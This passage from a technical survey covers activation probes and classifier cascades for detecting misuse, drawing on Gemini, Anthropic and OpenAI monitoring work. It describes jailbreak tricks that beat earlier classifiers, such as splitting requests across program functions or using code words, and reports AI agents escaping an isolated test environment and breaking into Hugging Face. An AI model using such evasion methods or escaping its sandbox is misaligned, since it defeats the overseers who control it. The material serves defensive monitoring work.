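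Other critics object to the standard of interpretability. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thinks it defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. In the Hindustan Times article, he adds that understanding each neuron would not guarantee a complete picture, because a harmless-looking neuron could combine with others to contribute to a harmful plan.

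*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, gives two harsher assessments. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center puts current understanding of the best models' inner workings at less than 0.01%. Hilton's figure doesn't directly contradict Cammarata's 90%, since a person can recognise what a neuron responds to without knowing how millions of neurons produce an answer.

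There are also no tests on commercial models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) expects at least part of the work to carry over to them but notes that their architectures are not public. The 90% estimate still rests on Goodfire's own audit. In late November 2026, inneratom-ai announced a labelling study to test the estimate independently.

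## Training probes that hold up on production traffic

A team that already knows what it wants to detect can train a probe on raw activations without deciding whether dictionaries or neurons are the better basis. Such a probe often scores well on test prompts that resemble its training data, but production traffic also contains million-token code bases, long conversations, and harmless requests that use the same vocabulary as harmful ones. Kramár and colleagues studied this problem with probes that read Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations and flag prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. Their simplest probe missed 14% of attacks in short prompts but 99% in very long ones.

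### Combining token scores into one verdict

The designs in the Gemini study differ mainly in how they combine per-token scores into one verdict for the whole prompt. Let xⱼ be the activation at token j of a prompt with n tokens.

The **mean linear** probe averages the scores:

f = (1/n) Σⱼ w · xⱼ

The **moving-average** probe uses the same weights w, but it keeps a running average that favours recent tokens and reports the highest value that this average reaches:

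mⱼ = α (w · xⱼ) + (1 − α) mⱼ₋₁

f = maxⱼ mⱼ

With α = 0.5, each token counts half as much as the one after it.

The other designs first pass each activation through a small two-layer network, which turns it into a shorter vector yⱼ. They then use several heads, each with its own learned vectors. In an **attention** probe, the vector qₕ determines how much weight head h gives each token, and vₕ determines the token's score:

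f = Σₕ [ Σⱼ exp(qₕ · yⱼ) (vₕ · yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(qₕ · yⱼ) ]

A **MultiMax** probe drops the weights and keeps only each head's highest score:

f = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ)

The **rolling-window attention** probe computes an attention-weighted average inside every window of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average. For one head, with j running from t − 9 to t:

rₜ = Σⱼ exp(q · yⱼ) (v · yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q · yⱼ)

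f = maxₜ rₜ

Averaging token scores fails on long prompts because the harmless tokens outweigh a short harmful passage. Suppose each token in a 200-token harmful passage scores 8, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags any prompt with a mean above 0. In a 1,000-token prompt, the mean is (200 × 8 − 800 × 1) / 1,000 = 0.8, so the probe flags it. In a million-token prompt, the same passage gives a mean of −0.998, so the probe misses it, and the score is almost the same as the −1 of a harmless prompt.

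Attention helps, but not enough for the long prompt. If each harmful token gets e⁵ (about 148) times the weight of an ordinary one, the 200 harmful tokens together have the weight of about 30,000 ordinary tokens, which is enough to dominate the short prompt but not the long one. The table shows the results for one head and includes a harmless prompt in which a single token scores 6 by accident and gets no extra attention.

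| Probe | Harmful passage in 1,000 tokens | Harmful passage in 1 million tokens | Harmless 1 million tokens with one stray score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean linear | 0.8 | −0.998 | −1.0 |
| Attention | 7.8 | −0.74 | −1.0 |
| Moving average | 8.0 | 8.0 | 2.5 |
| MultiMax | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Rolling-window attention | 8.0 | 8.0 | −0.3 |

The moving-average and MultiMax probes find the passage at any length, but they also flag the harmless prompt. Longer prompts are more likely to contain a stray score. If one token in a million has one, and tokens are independent, the chance is 0.1% for a 1,000-token prompt and 59% for a 900,000-token prompt. The rolling window requires high scores on several neighbouring tokens, or on one token that also gets most of the window's attention.

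### Data, weights and seeds in the Gemini study

Kramár and colleagues used different kinds of prompts in the training, validation and test sets, so that a probe would have to handle unfamiliar input to score well on the test set.

| Type of prompt | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short ordinary requests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short harmless security questions | Yes | No | Yes |
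| Multi-turn conversations, harmful and harmless | Yes | No | Yes |
| Very long prompts, harmful and harmless | No | No | Yes |
| Prompts designed to evade detection | No | No | Yes |

Even the types that appear in all three columns differ between them. The ordinary requests used for training came from one Google product, and those used for validation and testing came from another. None of the validation requests involved coding, but all of the test requests did.

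The training set had only 3,175 examples, and the probes trained on all of them at each of 1,000 steps. The researchers trained every design from 100 random starting points, called seeds, and kept the seed with the lowest validation error.

They also used the validation set to choose each probe's threshold, minimizing an error that counts some mistakes more than others. With M as the average miss rate on attacks, H as the average false-alarm rate on harmless security prompts, and O as the average false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts, this formula reproduces the published test errors:

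error = (5M + 2H + 50O) / 57

O has a large weight because attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of a million prompts are attacks. A probe with a miss rate of 8.6% and a false-alarm rate of 0.7% would catch about 91 of them but also flag about 7,000 harmless prompts.

### Results on long prompts and overall

The table compares the probes with three Gemini models given a written instruction to classify the prompt. It marks the rolling-window attention probe as selected because Kramár and colleagues chose it for their further experiments.

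| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | False alarms on long prompts | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 0.2% | 2.21% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Rolling-window attention, MultiMax rule at test time | 8.1% | 1.7% | 22.0% | 1.9% | 2.50% |
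| AlphaEvolve design | 9.7% | 4.8% | 32.1% | 1.7% | 2.53% |
| Rolling-window attention (selected) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 0.2% | 3.71% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Mean linear | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 13.6% | 8.63% |

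All the probes perform similarly on short attacks. The two probes that average over the whole prompt fail almost completely on long attacks, as in the invented example. The MultiMax and moving-average probes miss very few long attacks but produce many more false alarms. A MultiMax probe with 20 heads flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

For the probes trained only on short prompts, the miss rates on long attacks match counts out of 231 prompts, so the selected probe missed about seven and the mean linear probe missed all but two. With seven misses, the selected probe's true miss rate could be from about 1% to 6%, but the difference between the two probes is far too large to be chance.

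The mean linear probe might have done better with different training settings. On public datasets, a linear probe trained with the same software did much worse than an ordinary logistic regression from earlier work. Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap to training settings tuned for larger probes. Better settings would probably help on short prompts, but a long prompt would still dilute the average.

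According to the paper's text, the rolling-window probe with the MultiMax rule outperforms all the language models, but in the paper's table that probe's 2.50% error is lower than Flash Lite's and higher than Flash's and Pro's. The selected probe's error of 2.64% is also higher than Flash's 2.04%.

| Contribution to test error | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks | 1.45 | 1.01 |
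| False alarms on harmless security prompts | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| False alarms on ordinary prompts | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| Total, from rounded rates | 2.62 | 2.04 |

The probe does better than Flash on harmless security prompts and worse on the other two categories. Its false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts is less than half a percentage point higher, but this rate has a weight of 50, so the difference accounts for most of the gap.

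Different weights change the ranking. In an earlier version of the metric, which gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5, two rolling-window probes scored 0.87% and 0.88%, ahead of Pro at 0.94% and Flash at 1.32%. The ordinary attention probe also scored 0.94%, although it missed 92% of long attacks, so a team that looks only at the weighted total could deploy a probe that misses most of them.

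The ranking of the best probes is also uncertain. In resampling tests, the selected probe beat the older designs more than 99% of the time, but beat the AlphaEvolve design only 51% of the time. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best, tried about 2,500 probe designs and arrived at a variant of MultiMax. The search scored candidates partly on long prompts, so the AlphaEvolve design's result on long attacks is a less independent test than the selected probe's.

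Choosing the right design lowers test error more than trying many seeds. Keeping the best of 100 seeds instead of a typical one lowered the error by a median of 0.3 percentage points, while a typical seed of the best design had an error 3.9 points lower than a typical seed of the mean linear probe. For many designs, the seed chosen on the validation set did much worse on the test set than another seed would have, so a more representative validation set might improve the choice.

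People who deliberately try to avoid detection still get past every classifier in the study.

### Scoring a reply while the model writes it

While the Gemini probes classify prompts, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a linear probe that Anthropic trained to monitor whole exchanges, including the reply as it is generated. It targets requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its input is the activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, joined into one vector.

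Such a probe has to score every token, but its training data has only one label per exchange. A harmful exchange may begin with the same words as a harmless one, so training that weights every token equally pushes the probe to give those words a score between harmful and harmless.

Cunningham and colleagues changed the training in two ways. They average the scores over the last 16 tokens to get a smoothed score z̄ₜ, and they give each position a weight that rises steeply with that score:

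loss = Σₜ aₜ × BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ))

aₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ)

BCE is binary cross-entropy, the standard penalty for a wrong probability, and y is the label of the whole exchange. Suppose a harmful exchange has two positions, a harmless opening with a smoothed score of −4 and a harmful continuation with a score of 4. With equal weights, the loss is about 2.0, nearly all of it from the opening, which the probe scored correctly. With the new weights, the opening has almost no influence and the loss is 0.02.

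In a harmless exchange with the same two scores, the new weights raise the loss from 2.0 to 4.0. This matches production use, where a single false alarm is enough to stop a reply. When the probe runs live, a moving average replaces the 16-token window because the average needs only one stored number.

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people hired to attack the system. They set its threshold to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and the two together worked best. Reading every layer lowered the attack success rate to about 1.4%, and every smaller selection of layers did worse. But the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than Anthropic's separate language-model classifiers did.

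These results aren't comparable with the Gemini table, because the topics, data and measures all differ, and Kramár and colleagues did not test probes that read every layer. Still, both teams combined scores over short windows of text, ten tokens in one case and 16 in the other. Anthropic tried several window sizes and found that shorter and much longer ones worked less well.

### Storing activations or recomputing them

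Kramár and colleagues recommend saving activations to disk. They run Gemini once on large TPU machines and save one layer's activations for all the training, validation and test prompts. A single small TPU machine can then train the probes, and ordinary CPUs can evaluate them, because neither has to hold Gemini.

Activations from short prompts are easy to store. Gemini's width is not public, but with a width of 4,096 and two bytes per number, one token's activation would take 8.2 kilobytes. If the 3,175 training prompts average 1,000 tokens, their activations would take about 26 gigabytes and fit in memory all at once. A single million-token prompt would take 8.2 gigabytes, and the 812 harmless long prompts in the test set, which average more than 900,000 tokens each, would take at least 6 terabytes. The team therefore split the long test prompts among many CPU workers.

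Training on long prompts was harder still, because the program had to keep moving data in and out of the TPUs' memory. The researchers built a custom loading system that made TPU use about five times as efficient, but they report that training with long prompts cost 22 times as much as training with short ones. Training with long prompts lowered the attention probe's test error from 3.53% to 2.38%. Rolling-window designs came close to the lower error without any long training prompts.

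A 22-fold increase may be acceptable when training one final probe, but not when training with 100 seeds or searching through 2,500 designs. A team could therefore search using short prompts and train only the best design on long ones. Kramár and colleagues did not report a rolling-window probe trained this way.

Cunningham and colleagues give the opposite advice on storage. They found that moving activations to main memory or cloud storage took far longer than recomputing them, so they run the language model inside the training loop. Kramár and colleagues think the reason is the number of layers, and a rough calculation supports this.

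The table below uses a model with 27 billion parameters, 46 layers and a width of 4,096, the dimensions from a cost example in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. It covers 100 million tokens and assumes a disk speed of 2 gigabytes per second and eight GPUs that each perform 200 trillion operations per second.

| | One layer | 14 layers | All 46 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data per token | 8.2 KB | 115 KB | 377 KB |
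| Storage | 0.8 TB | 11.5 TB | 37.7 TB |
| Time to read from disk | 7 minutes | 1.6 hours | 5.2 hours |
| Time to recompute | 28–56 minutes | 56 minutes | 56 minutes |

For one layer, reading stored activations is four to eight times as fast as recomputing them. It is four times as fast if recomputing stops at the probe's layer, halfway through the model. Even including the time to write the data, storage is faster from the second use onward. For all 46 layers, recomputing is faster unless the disks can deliver more than 11 gigabytes per second.

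Under these assumptions, the two methods are equally fast at about eight layers. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) describes probes that fall between the two cases. They read 12 to 14 layers, taking every second one because neighbouring layers often hold similar information. A team training such probes would need to measure its own disk speed before choosing between the two methods.

How much time stored activations save also depends on how a team runs its experiments. Cunningham and colleagues train several probes at once on the same freshly computed activations, so they need only one pass through the model for all of them. This approach would also suit a comparison of 100 seeds. It is less useful for a search like AlphaEvolve's, where each new design depends on earlier results, so stored activations save more time there.

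### Labels, hard negatives and customer text

A probe's behaviour depends heavily on its harmless training examples. If they are all about cooking and travel, the probe can separate them from attacks by learning to recognise the topic of computer security. It would then flag security professionals and students.

To prevent this, teams add hard negatives, which are harmless examples that resemble harmful ones. In the Gemini study, security experts collected and labelled short examples, such as a question about how a well-known data breach happened. The study also includes synthetic conversations that seem to be leading to an attack but never include one. Even so, the selected probe flagged 6.7% of the short security questions and 11.5% of the harmless conversations, compared with 0.7% of short ordinary requests.

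Real customer messages would be the most representative training data, but privacy limits their use. Google used samples of real traffic with personal information removed. Anthropic trained its probe on synthetic examples, as Goodfire did with its detector for Rakuten. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that data closer to production traffic could improve future classifiers.

Adding more synthetic data is easy but does not always improve a probe. Anthropic trained its probe on only about a quarter of the available exchanges because adding more did not improve it. Replacing yes-or-no labels with probabilities from a larger classifier also made little difference.

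Variety may matter more, as *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) also concludes. In the Gemini study, only 41 of the 3,175 training examples were multi-turn attacks, and the selected probe missed 26% of such attacks in testing, about twice as many as Flash did. The small number of examples is a plausible cause, but the researchers did not test whether adding more would help.

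Synthetic test prompts can also overlap with the training data. Kramár and colleagues built long attacks by combining a short harmful request with public code repositories. When they checked 2,147 of these prompts, 1,711 contained a request that also appeared in the training set of short prompts. They removed all 1,711, since a probe could have classified them correctly by memorising the requests. A team can avoid this overlap by splitting the short requests into training and test sets before generating long prompts from them.

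The balance between harmful and harmless examples affects some probe designs more than others. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) represents each activation by its distances to reference examples, so that one probe can work on several models. With these inputs, attention probes did consistently worse than mean linear probes when one class was much larger, and balancing the classes helped substantially. On ordinary activations, the two designs performed about equally well.

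A team that can't store customer messages can still measure how often a probe flags live traffic. If attacks are very rare, nearly all the flags are false alarms, so the flag rate is a good estimate of the false-alarm rate and requires no labels. It doesn't measure missed attacks, which the team can estimate only from examples it already has.

### Testing on unfamiliar datasets

Ordinary cross-validation can overstate how well probes perform. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) trained linear probes on four open models, using 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. Ordinary cross-validation, which draws training and test prompts from the same datasets, gave AUROC scores 8.0 to 16.5 points higher than holding out one whole dataset at a time for testing.

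Part of the reason is that datasets differ in style and format as well as in content. A classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy. If one dataset contains only attacks, a probe can score well by recognising that dataset's style. Of the SAE features that contributed most to the probes' decisions, 28–44% were shortcuts of this kind.

*Latent Undertow* (2026) found that ordinary typos can also mislead a probe. When the typos were concentrated in one place, a probe that read only the last token of the user's message lost about 12 percentage points, while probes that combined scores from the whole message lost at most half a point. When every second word had a typo, a plain average was at a disadvantage because, unlike attention and maximum rules, it can't give damaged tokens less weight.

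Newer papers use the Gemini designs as baselines. *Speculative Probing* (2026), for example, compares its method with MultiMax in tests on multilingual safety and on repetition in a model's reasoning.

*Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) changes the model's input rather than the probe. It adds an instruction after the user's message asking the model to classify it, then trains the probe on the resulting activations. This consistently improved detection on datasets the probe was not trained on. Even an instruction with no meaningful criterion helped the probe rank harmful prompts above harmless ones. Naming the real criterion also improved precision at low false-alarm rates, which matter most in production.

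This method takes more compute than a probe that only reads existing activations, because the model has to process the extra instruction for every message. The instruction must also stay out of the text that the model uses to write its reply. The paper's tests covered single chat messages and did not establish whether the gain extends to multi-turn conversations, tool calls, or code-heavy text.

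## Running probes on live requests

On a live server, a probe has to score text that arrives in pieces, some of which the engine takes from a cache, and it has to finish before the user has read the reply. The probe adds very little computation, so most of the work is keeping a correct running score for every request and deciding what to do when a score is high.

### From prompt to score

Suppose a user sends a 3,000-token prompt to a model with a linear probe at its middle layer. When prefill reaches that layer, the GPU multiplies each token's activation by the probe's weights, which gives 3,000 scores. The server combines the scores and compares the result with a threshold before it sends any of the reply. During decode, each step adds one token and one score, and the server can repeat the check.

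Only the scores have to leave the GPU. A score takes four bytes, about 1/2,000 the size of an activation of width 4,096. The engine already sends each new token to the CPU, so it can send the score with it.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a linear probe on all 46 layers of a model of this width needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

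### Updating the score token by token

The probe designs in the Gemini study don't have to reprocess earlier tokens when a new one arrives. Each stores only a few numbers per request.

| Probe | Update for a new token | Numbers to store |
|---|---|---|
| Mean linear | Add the score to a sum and count the token | 2 |
| Moving average | Mix the score into the average and keep the highest average so far | 2 |
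| MultiMax | Keep the larger of the old maximum and the new score | 1 per head |
| Attention | Adjust the weighted average | 2 per head |
| Rolling-window attention | Drop the oldest of ten tokens, add the new one and keep the highest average so far | About 20 per head |

The attention probe is the least obvious case, because every new token reduces the share of weight that earlier tokens receive. Kramár and colleagues show that each head needs only its current average A and the total weight Z. If the new token has an attention score s and a value v, the update is

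Z_new = Z + e^s

A_new = A + (e^s / Z_new) × (v − A).

For example, suppose the first two tokens both have s = 0 and v = −1, so Z = 2 and A = −1. A third token with s = 2 and v = 8 raises Z to 9.39 and receives 79% of the weight. The average rises to −1 + 0.787 × 9 ≈ 6.1, which matches the average computed over all three tokens at once.

In 32-bit arithmetic, e^s overflows once s exceeds about 88. The program therefore stores ℓ = log Z and updates it with

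ℓ_new = m + log(e^(ℓ−m) + e^(s−m)),

where m is the larger of ℓ and s. The new token's share of the weight is then e^(s − ℓ_new). With ten heads, the probe stores 20 numbers, or 80 bytes, however long the text is.

If prefill splits a prompt into chunks, the program can calculate A and Z for each chunk, then merge two chunks by adding their Z values and averaging their A values, weighted by Z.

An attention score can fall again after crossing the threshold, unlike a MultiMax score, which never falls. If 100 more tokens with s = 0 and v = −1 followed in the example, the average would drop from 6.1 to −0.4. A server using an attention score therefore has to check it at every step or store the highest value, because a single check at the end of the reply would miss the peak.

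In speculative decoding, the large model computes activations for all the draft tokens it checks, including those it rejects. The program should update the score only after the engine accepts a token, because it can't remove a rejected token from a running maximum afterwards.

### Cached prefixes

Prefix caching can hide earlier messages from a probe. A user might make a harmful request in one message and write only "continue" in the next. The new tokens' activations may carry some trace of the earlier request, but the scores from the request itself are missing.

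The server can solve this by storing the probe's running numbers alongside the cached keys and values. Each token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the stored numbers are valid for any request that begins with the same text. Engines divide the cache into blocks and can reuse a prefix up to the end of any block, so the server needs to store the numbers as they stood at the end of each block.

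This takes very little memory. With blocks of 16 tokens, a ten-head attention probe adds 80 bytes to each block. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model, the keys and values for the same 16 tokens take about 5 megabytes. A rolling-window probe needs more because it also stores the scores of the last few tokens, but still less than a kilobyte per block.

The stored numbers become useless when the team changes the probe's weights, so each entry needs a version number. Once a running maximum crosses the threshold, it stays above it for the rest of the conversation. If a reviewer has cleared the earlier messages, the server has to record that, or it will send the conversation for review at every turn.

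### Acting on a high score

When a score crosses the threshold, the server can log the request, send it to a stronger classifier, or stop the reply. According to Latent Space, Rakuten's detector for personal data keeps private data from reaching outside providers.

Checking a reply with a stronger classifier takes time. If the model writes 50 tokens per second and the classifier needs half a second, the model produces 25 more tokens before the result arrives. The server can hold them back, which causes a short pause for the user, or send them and risk showing part of a harmful answer. If the server holds text back only after a high probe score, most users see no delay.

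### A cascade with two thresholds

The Gemini cascade combines a probe with a language model that reads the text. It uses two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

- if the score is at most τ₁, the server lets the prompt through;
- if the score is between τ₁ and τ₂, the language model decides;
- if the score is at least τ₂, the server flags the prompt without asking the language model.

The simplest way to choose the thresholds is to place them at equal distances on either side of the probe's ordinary threshold. Kramár and colleagues instead search for the best pair on validation data. The invented example below shows how this works with six prompts.

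| Prompt | Probe score | Correct label | Language model's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | Harmless | Harmless |
| B | −2 | Harmless | Harmful |
| C | −1 | Harmful | Harmful |
| D | 1 | Harmless | Harmless |
| E | 3 | Harmful | Harmless |
| F | 5 | Harmful | Harmful |

The search starts with the language model classifying every prompt, which gives two errors, B and E. It then moves prompts to the probe, working inward from both ends of the list. Moving A and F changes only the amount of compute used. Moving B and E removes both errors, but moving either C or D would add one.

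The best thresholds therefore lie between B and C and between D and E, for example at −1.5 and 2. With these thresholds, the cascade makes no errors and calls the language model for only two of the six prompts. The probe alone would make at least one error at any threshold.

On real data, the program weights missed attacks and false alarms as the study does. It calculates how much error each step adds per call saved, separately for each end of the score range, then merges the two lists and takes the steps that add the least error per call first. Sorting the prompts by score is the slowest part, so the search stays fast even on large validation sets.

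A team with a fixed budget can also mix two pairs of thresholds. If one pair sends 2% of prompts to the language model and another sends 10%, using the second pair for a random quarter of requests gives an average of 4%. Mixing is never needed when using the pair with the lowest error. Kramár and colleagues warn that attackers can exploit the randomness by resubmitting a prompt. If a random rule catches a prompt 90% of the time, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 attempts will get through.

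### Results for the Gemini cascade

The cascade of the selected rolling-window probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower test error than either one alone. The paper's main text and a chart give the share of prompts that reached Flash as 8%, but an appendix gives about 3% for what it describes as the same setting. At a million prompts per day, these shares would mean 80,000 or about 30,000 calls to Flash, so a team planning a similar system should measure the share on its own traffic.

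Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can beat Flash at about one-fiftieth of its cost. If all prompts cost the same, that would mean sending about 2% of them to Flash. The reported cost may be for a less expensive setting than the one with the lowest error, or the prompts that reached Flash may have been shorter than average.

The accuracy gain is uncertain because the error bars of most settings overlap, and because the researchers used the test results to identify the lowest-error setting, which may make it look slightly better than it is. The cost saving is much larger than these uncertainties.

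Combining a probe with a less accurate language model can still lower the error if the two make different mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite alone had a higher error than the selected probe, but combining them lowered the error. McKenzie and colleagues, in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), found the same with a fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter Gemma model.

McKenzie and colleagues instead rank the probe's scores, send the k% closest to the median to a language model, and average its score with the probe's. This rule could fail if a team took the median from live traffic. When nearly all requests are harmless, the median request is an ordinary harmless one, and the doubtful cases are near the top of the ranking. The team would need to take the median from a more balanced dataset or use fixed thresholds.

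### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's cascade developed from a system with two language-model classifiers, one for the prompt and one for the reply. Attackers got past the prompt classifier by splitting a request across the functions of a program and having the model reassemble it. They got past the reply classifier by having the model use code words, such as calling chemicals "food flavorings". Cunningham and colleagues replaced both with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt.

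The exchange classifier was more robust but took 50% more compute to run. The researchers then placed a smaller classifier in front of a larger one, and finally replaced the smaller one with a linear probe. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) had already found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model.

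In the final system, the probe scores every exchange as the model writes. If its score exceeds a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the system combines the two scores before they are converted to probabilities:

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −4, the result is 1.65 − 1.80 = −0.15, so the classifier's score slightly outweighs the probe's. Unlike the Gemini cascade, this design never refuses a request on the probe's score alone.

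Combining the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's worked better than using either alone. When ranking exchanges from attack attempts, the probe agreed with the Haiku classifier less than a second language-model classifier did. The researchers chose the weights for these comparisons using the same attacks they tested on, so the reported gain may be slightly too large.

The table compares the four systems. A high-risk attack is one that got answers to more than five of eight test questions on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

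| System | Relative compute | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Refusal rate on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large classifier | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system therefore uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier and eight times less than the cascade without a probe. In that cascade, according to the paper's other figures, the large classifier processed about 10% of traffic and used 23% of the compute, or 6.4 of the 27.8 points. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on only 5.5% of traffic, which reduces the large classifier's compute from 6.4 points to 3.5.

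Anthropic measured the refusal rate in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The system scored real requests without acting on them. Out of a million requests, the probe would send about 55,000 to the second stage, and the system would refuse 500. More than 99% of the exchanges that reached the second stage would continue.

The paper's summary compares the new system's 0.05% refusal rate with 0.38% in Anthropic's original 2025 study. The table shows a smaller improvement, from 0.073% for the researchers' own version of the older design to 0.05%. The new system refused more requests than either the exchange classifier or the earlier cascade.

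The evidence that the final system is more robust is weaker than the evidence that it uses less compute. If it were no more robust than the earlier cascade, there would still be about a 50% chance of testers finding at most one high-risk attack in 198,000 attempts. At the oldest system's rate, the chance would still be about 12%. The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a method that got it to answer all eight questions at that level of detail. Experts outside the bounty program found such methods for the earlier cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort.

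Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* (2026) that Anthropic now uses probes to flag potential trouble before an answer reaches the user. Companies can also buy this kind of monitoring. Goodfire's *Our Series B* lists monitors that run during inference among the main uses of its platform.

### False alarms when bad sessions are rare

A probe can look accurate in tests and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one session in 1,000 is bad, and a probe catches 94% of bad sessions but also flags 8.7% of harmless ones. Out of a million sessions, it flags

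- 0.94 × 1,000 = 940 bad sessions;
- 0.087 × 999,000 ≈ 86,900 harmless sessions.

Only 940 of about 87,900 flags (1.1%) are correct. The table shows how that share changes with a lower false-alarm rate or a second stage. The second stage is assumed to confirm 90% of the bad sessions it receives and 1% of the harmless ones.

| Detector | Bad sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Correct flags |
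|---|---|---|---|
| 8.7% false alarms | 940 | 86,900 | 1.1% |
| 1% false alarms | 940 | 9,990 | 8.6% |
| 0.1% false alarms | 940 | 999 | 48% |
| 8.7% false alarms, then a second stage | 846 | 869 | 49% |

Refusing every request that the first probe flags would block nearly 87,000 harmless sessions. Having people review every flag would also be impractical, because at two minutes each it would take about 2,900 hours, a day's work for 366 reviewers. The second stage reduces the flags to about 1,700, which seven reviewers could check in a day.

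The second stage also misses some bad sessions, so the overall catch rate falls from 94% to 85%. The first stage should have a low threshold, since later stages can't recover the sessions it misses. The calculation assumes that the second stage does equally well on all harmless sessions. If the harmless sessions that the probe wrongly flags are also hard for the language model to classify, more false alarms will remain.

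### Many probes, changing traffic and logs

Adding more linear probes takes little computation. A thousand of them on one layer of width 4,096 take about 4 million multiplications per token, 0.05% of what an 8-billion-parameter model uses. The Gemini probes first pass each activation through two layers of width 100, so each takes about 100 times as much computation as a linear probe. A hundred of those on the same 4,096-wide layer would add about 0.5% to the model's computation.

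False alarms limit the number of probes sooner than computation does. If each of 100 probes flags 0.1% of harmless sessions, and their errors are independent, 9.5% of harmless sessions will trigger at least one probe. A team that adds probes has to make each threshold stricter or send more sessions to the second stage.

The right threshold can also change as users bring new topics, languages or file types. Tracking the share of requests that each probe flags is a simple way to check for this. With a normal rate of 0.05%, a million requests produce about 500 flags, and chance alone rarely moves the count by more than 45, so a rise to 600 needs an explanation. A fall is harder to interpret, because there may be fewer attacks or attackers may have found a new way to avoid the probe.

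For each flag, the server can log the score, the threshold, the model and probe versions, and the token where the score peaked, so a reviewer can start with the passage that caused the flag. Storing one score per token for a billion tokens takes 4 gigabytes, while storing activations for the same tokens from one layer of width 4,096 would take 8.2 terabytes. A new probe or threshold can first run in a shadow deployment, as Anthropic's did. A model update may require retraining the probe.

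### Who reviews the flags

OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents is a detailed example of a review process. The company expanded it after agents in an internal cybersecurity test broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) describes four layers, each of which uses more computation than the one before:

1. Probes look for worrying patterns in the activations. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible, even at the cost of false alarms.
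2. A language model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use.
3. An investigating agent reads the full history and can run code in an isolated environment. One version looks for security problems that need action, and another looks for behaviour worth studying.
4. For sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person.

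OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the traffic that the probes don't flag to the second layer, because it is still testing whether they detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. In the earlier example, the probe missed 60 bad sessions out of a million. A 5% sample of the unflagged sessions would require about 45,600 more reviews and contain about three of those 60. Three cases are too few for a good estimate, since they are consistent with about 12 to 175 missed sessions. After 30 such days, the sample would contain about 90 cases, enough to estimate the number missed to within roughly 20% if the reviewing model recognised them all.

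The most sensitive traffic goes straight to the language-model reviewer without passing through the probes. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, this traffic includes reinforcement learning runs for frontier models and internal use of the coding tool Codex. OpenAI can afford to review all of it, but reviewing every public chat would cost far more.

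OpenAI replayed the recorded Hugging Face incident with the new monitors running. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Diario TI notes that no outside group has published a check of this result.

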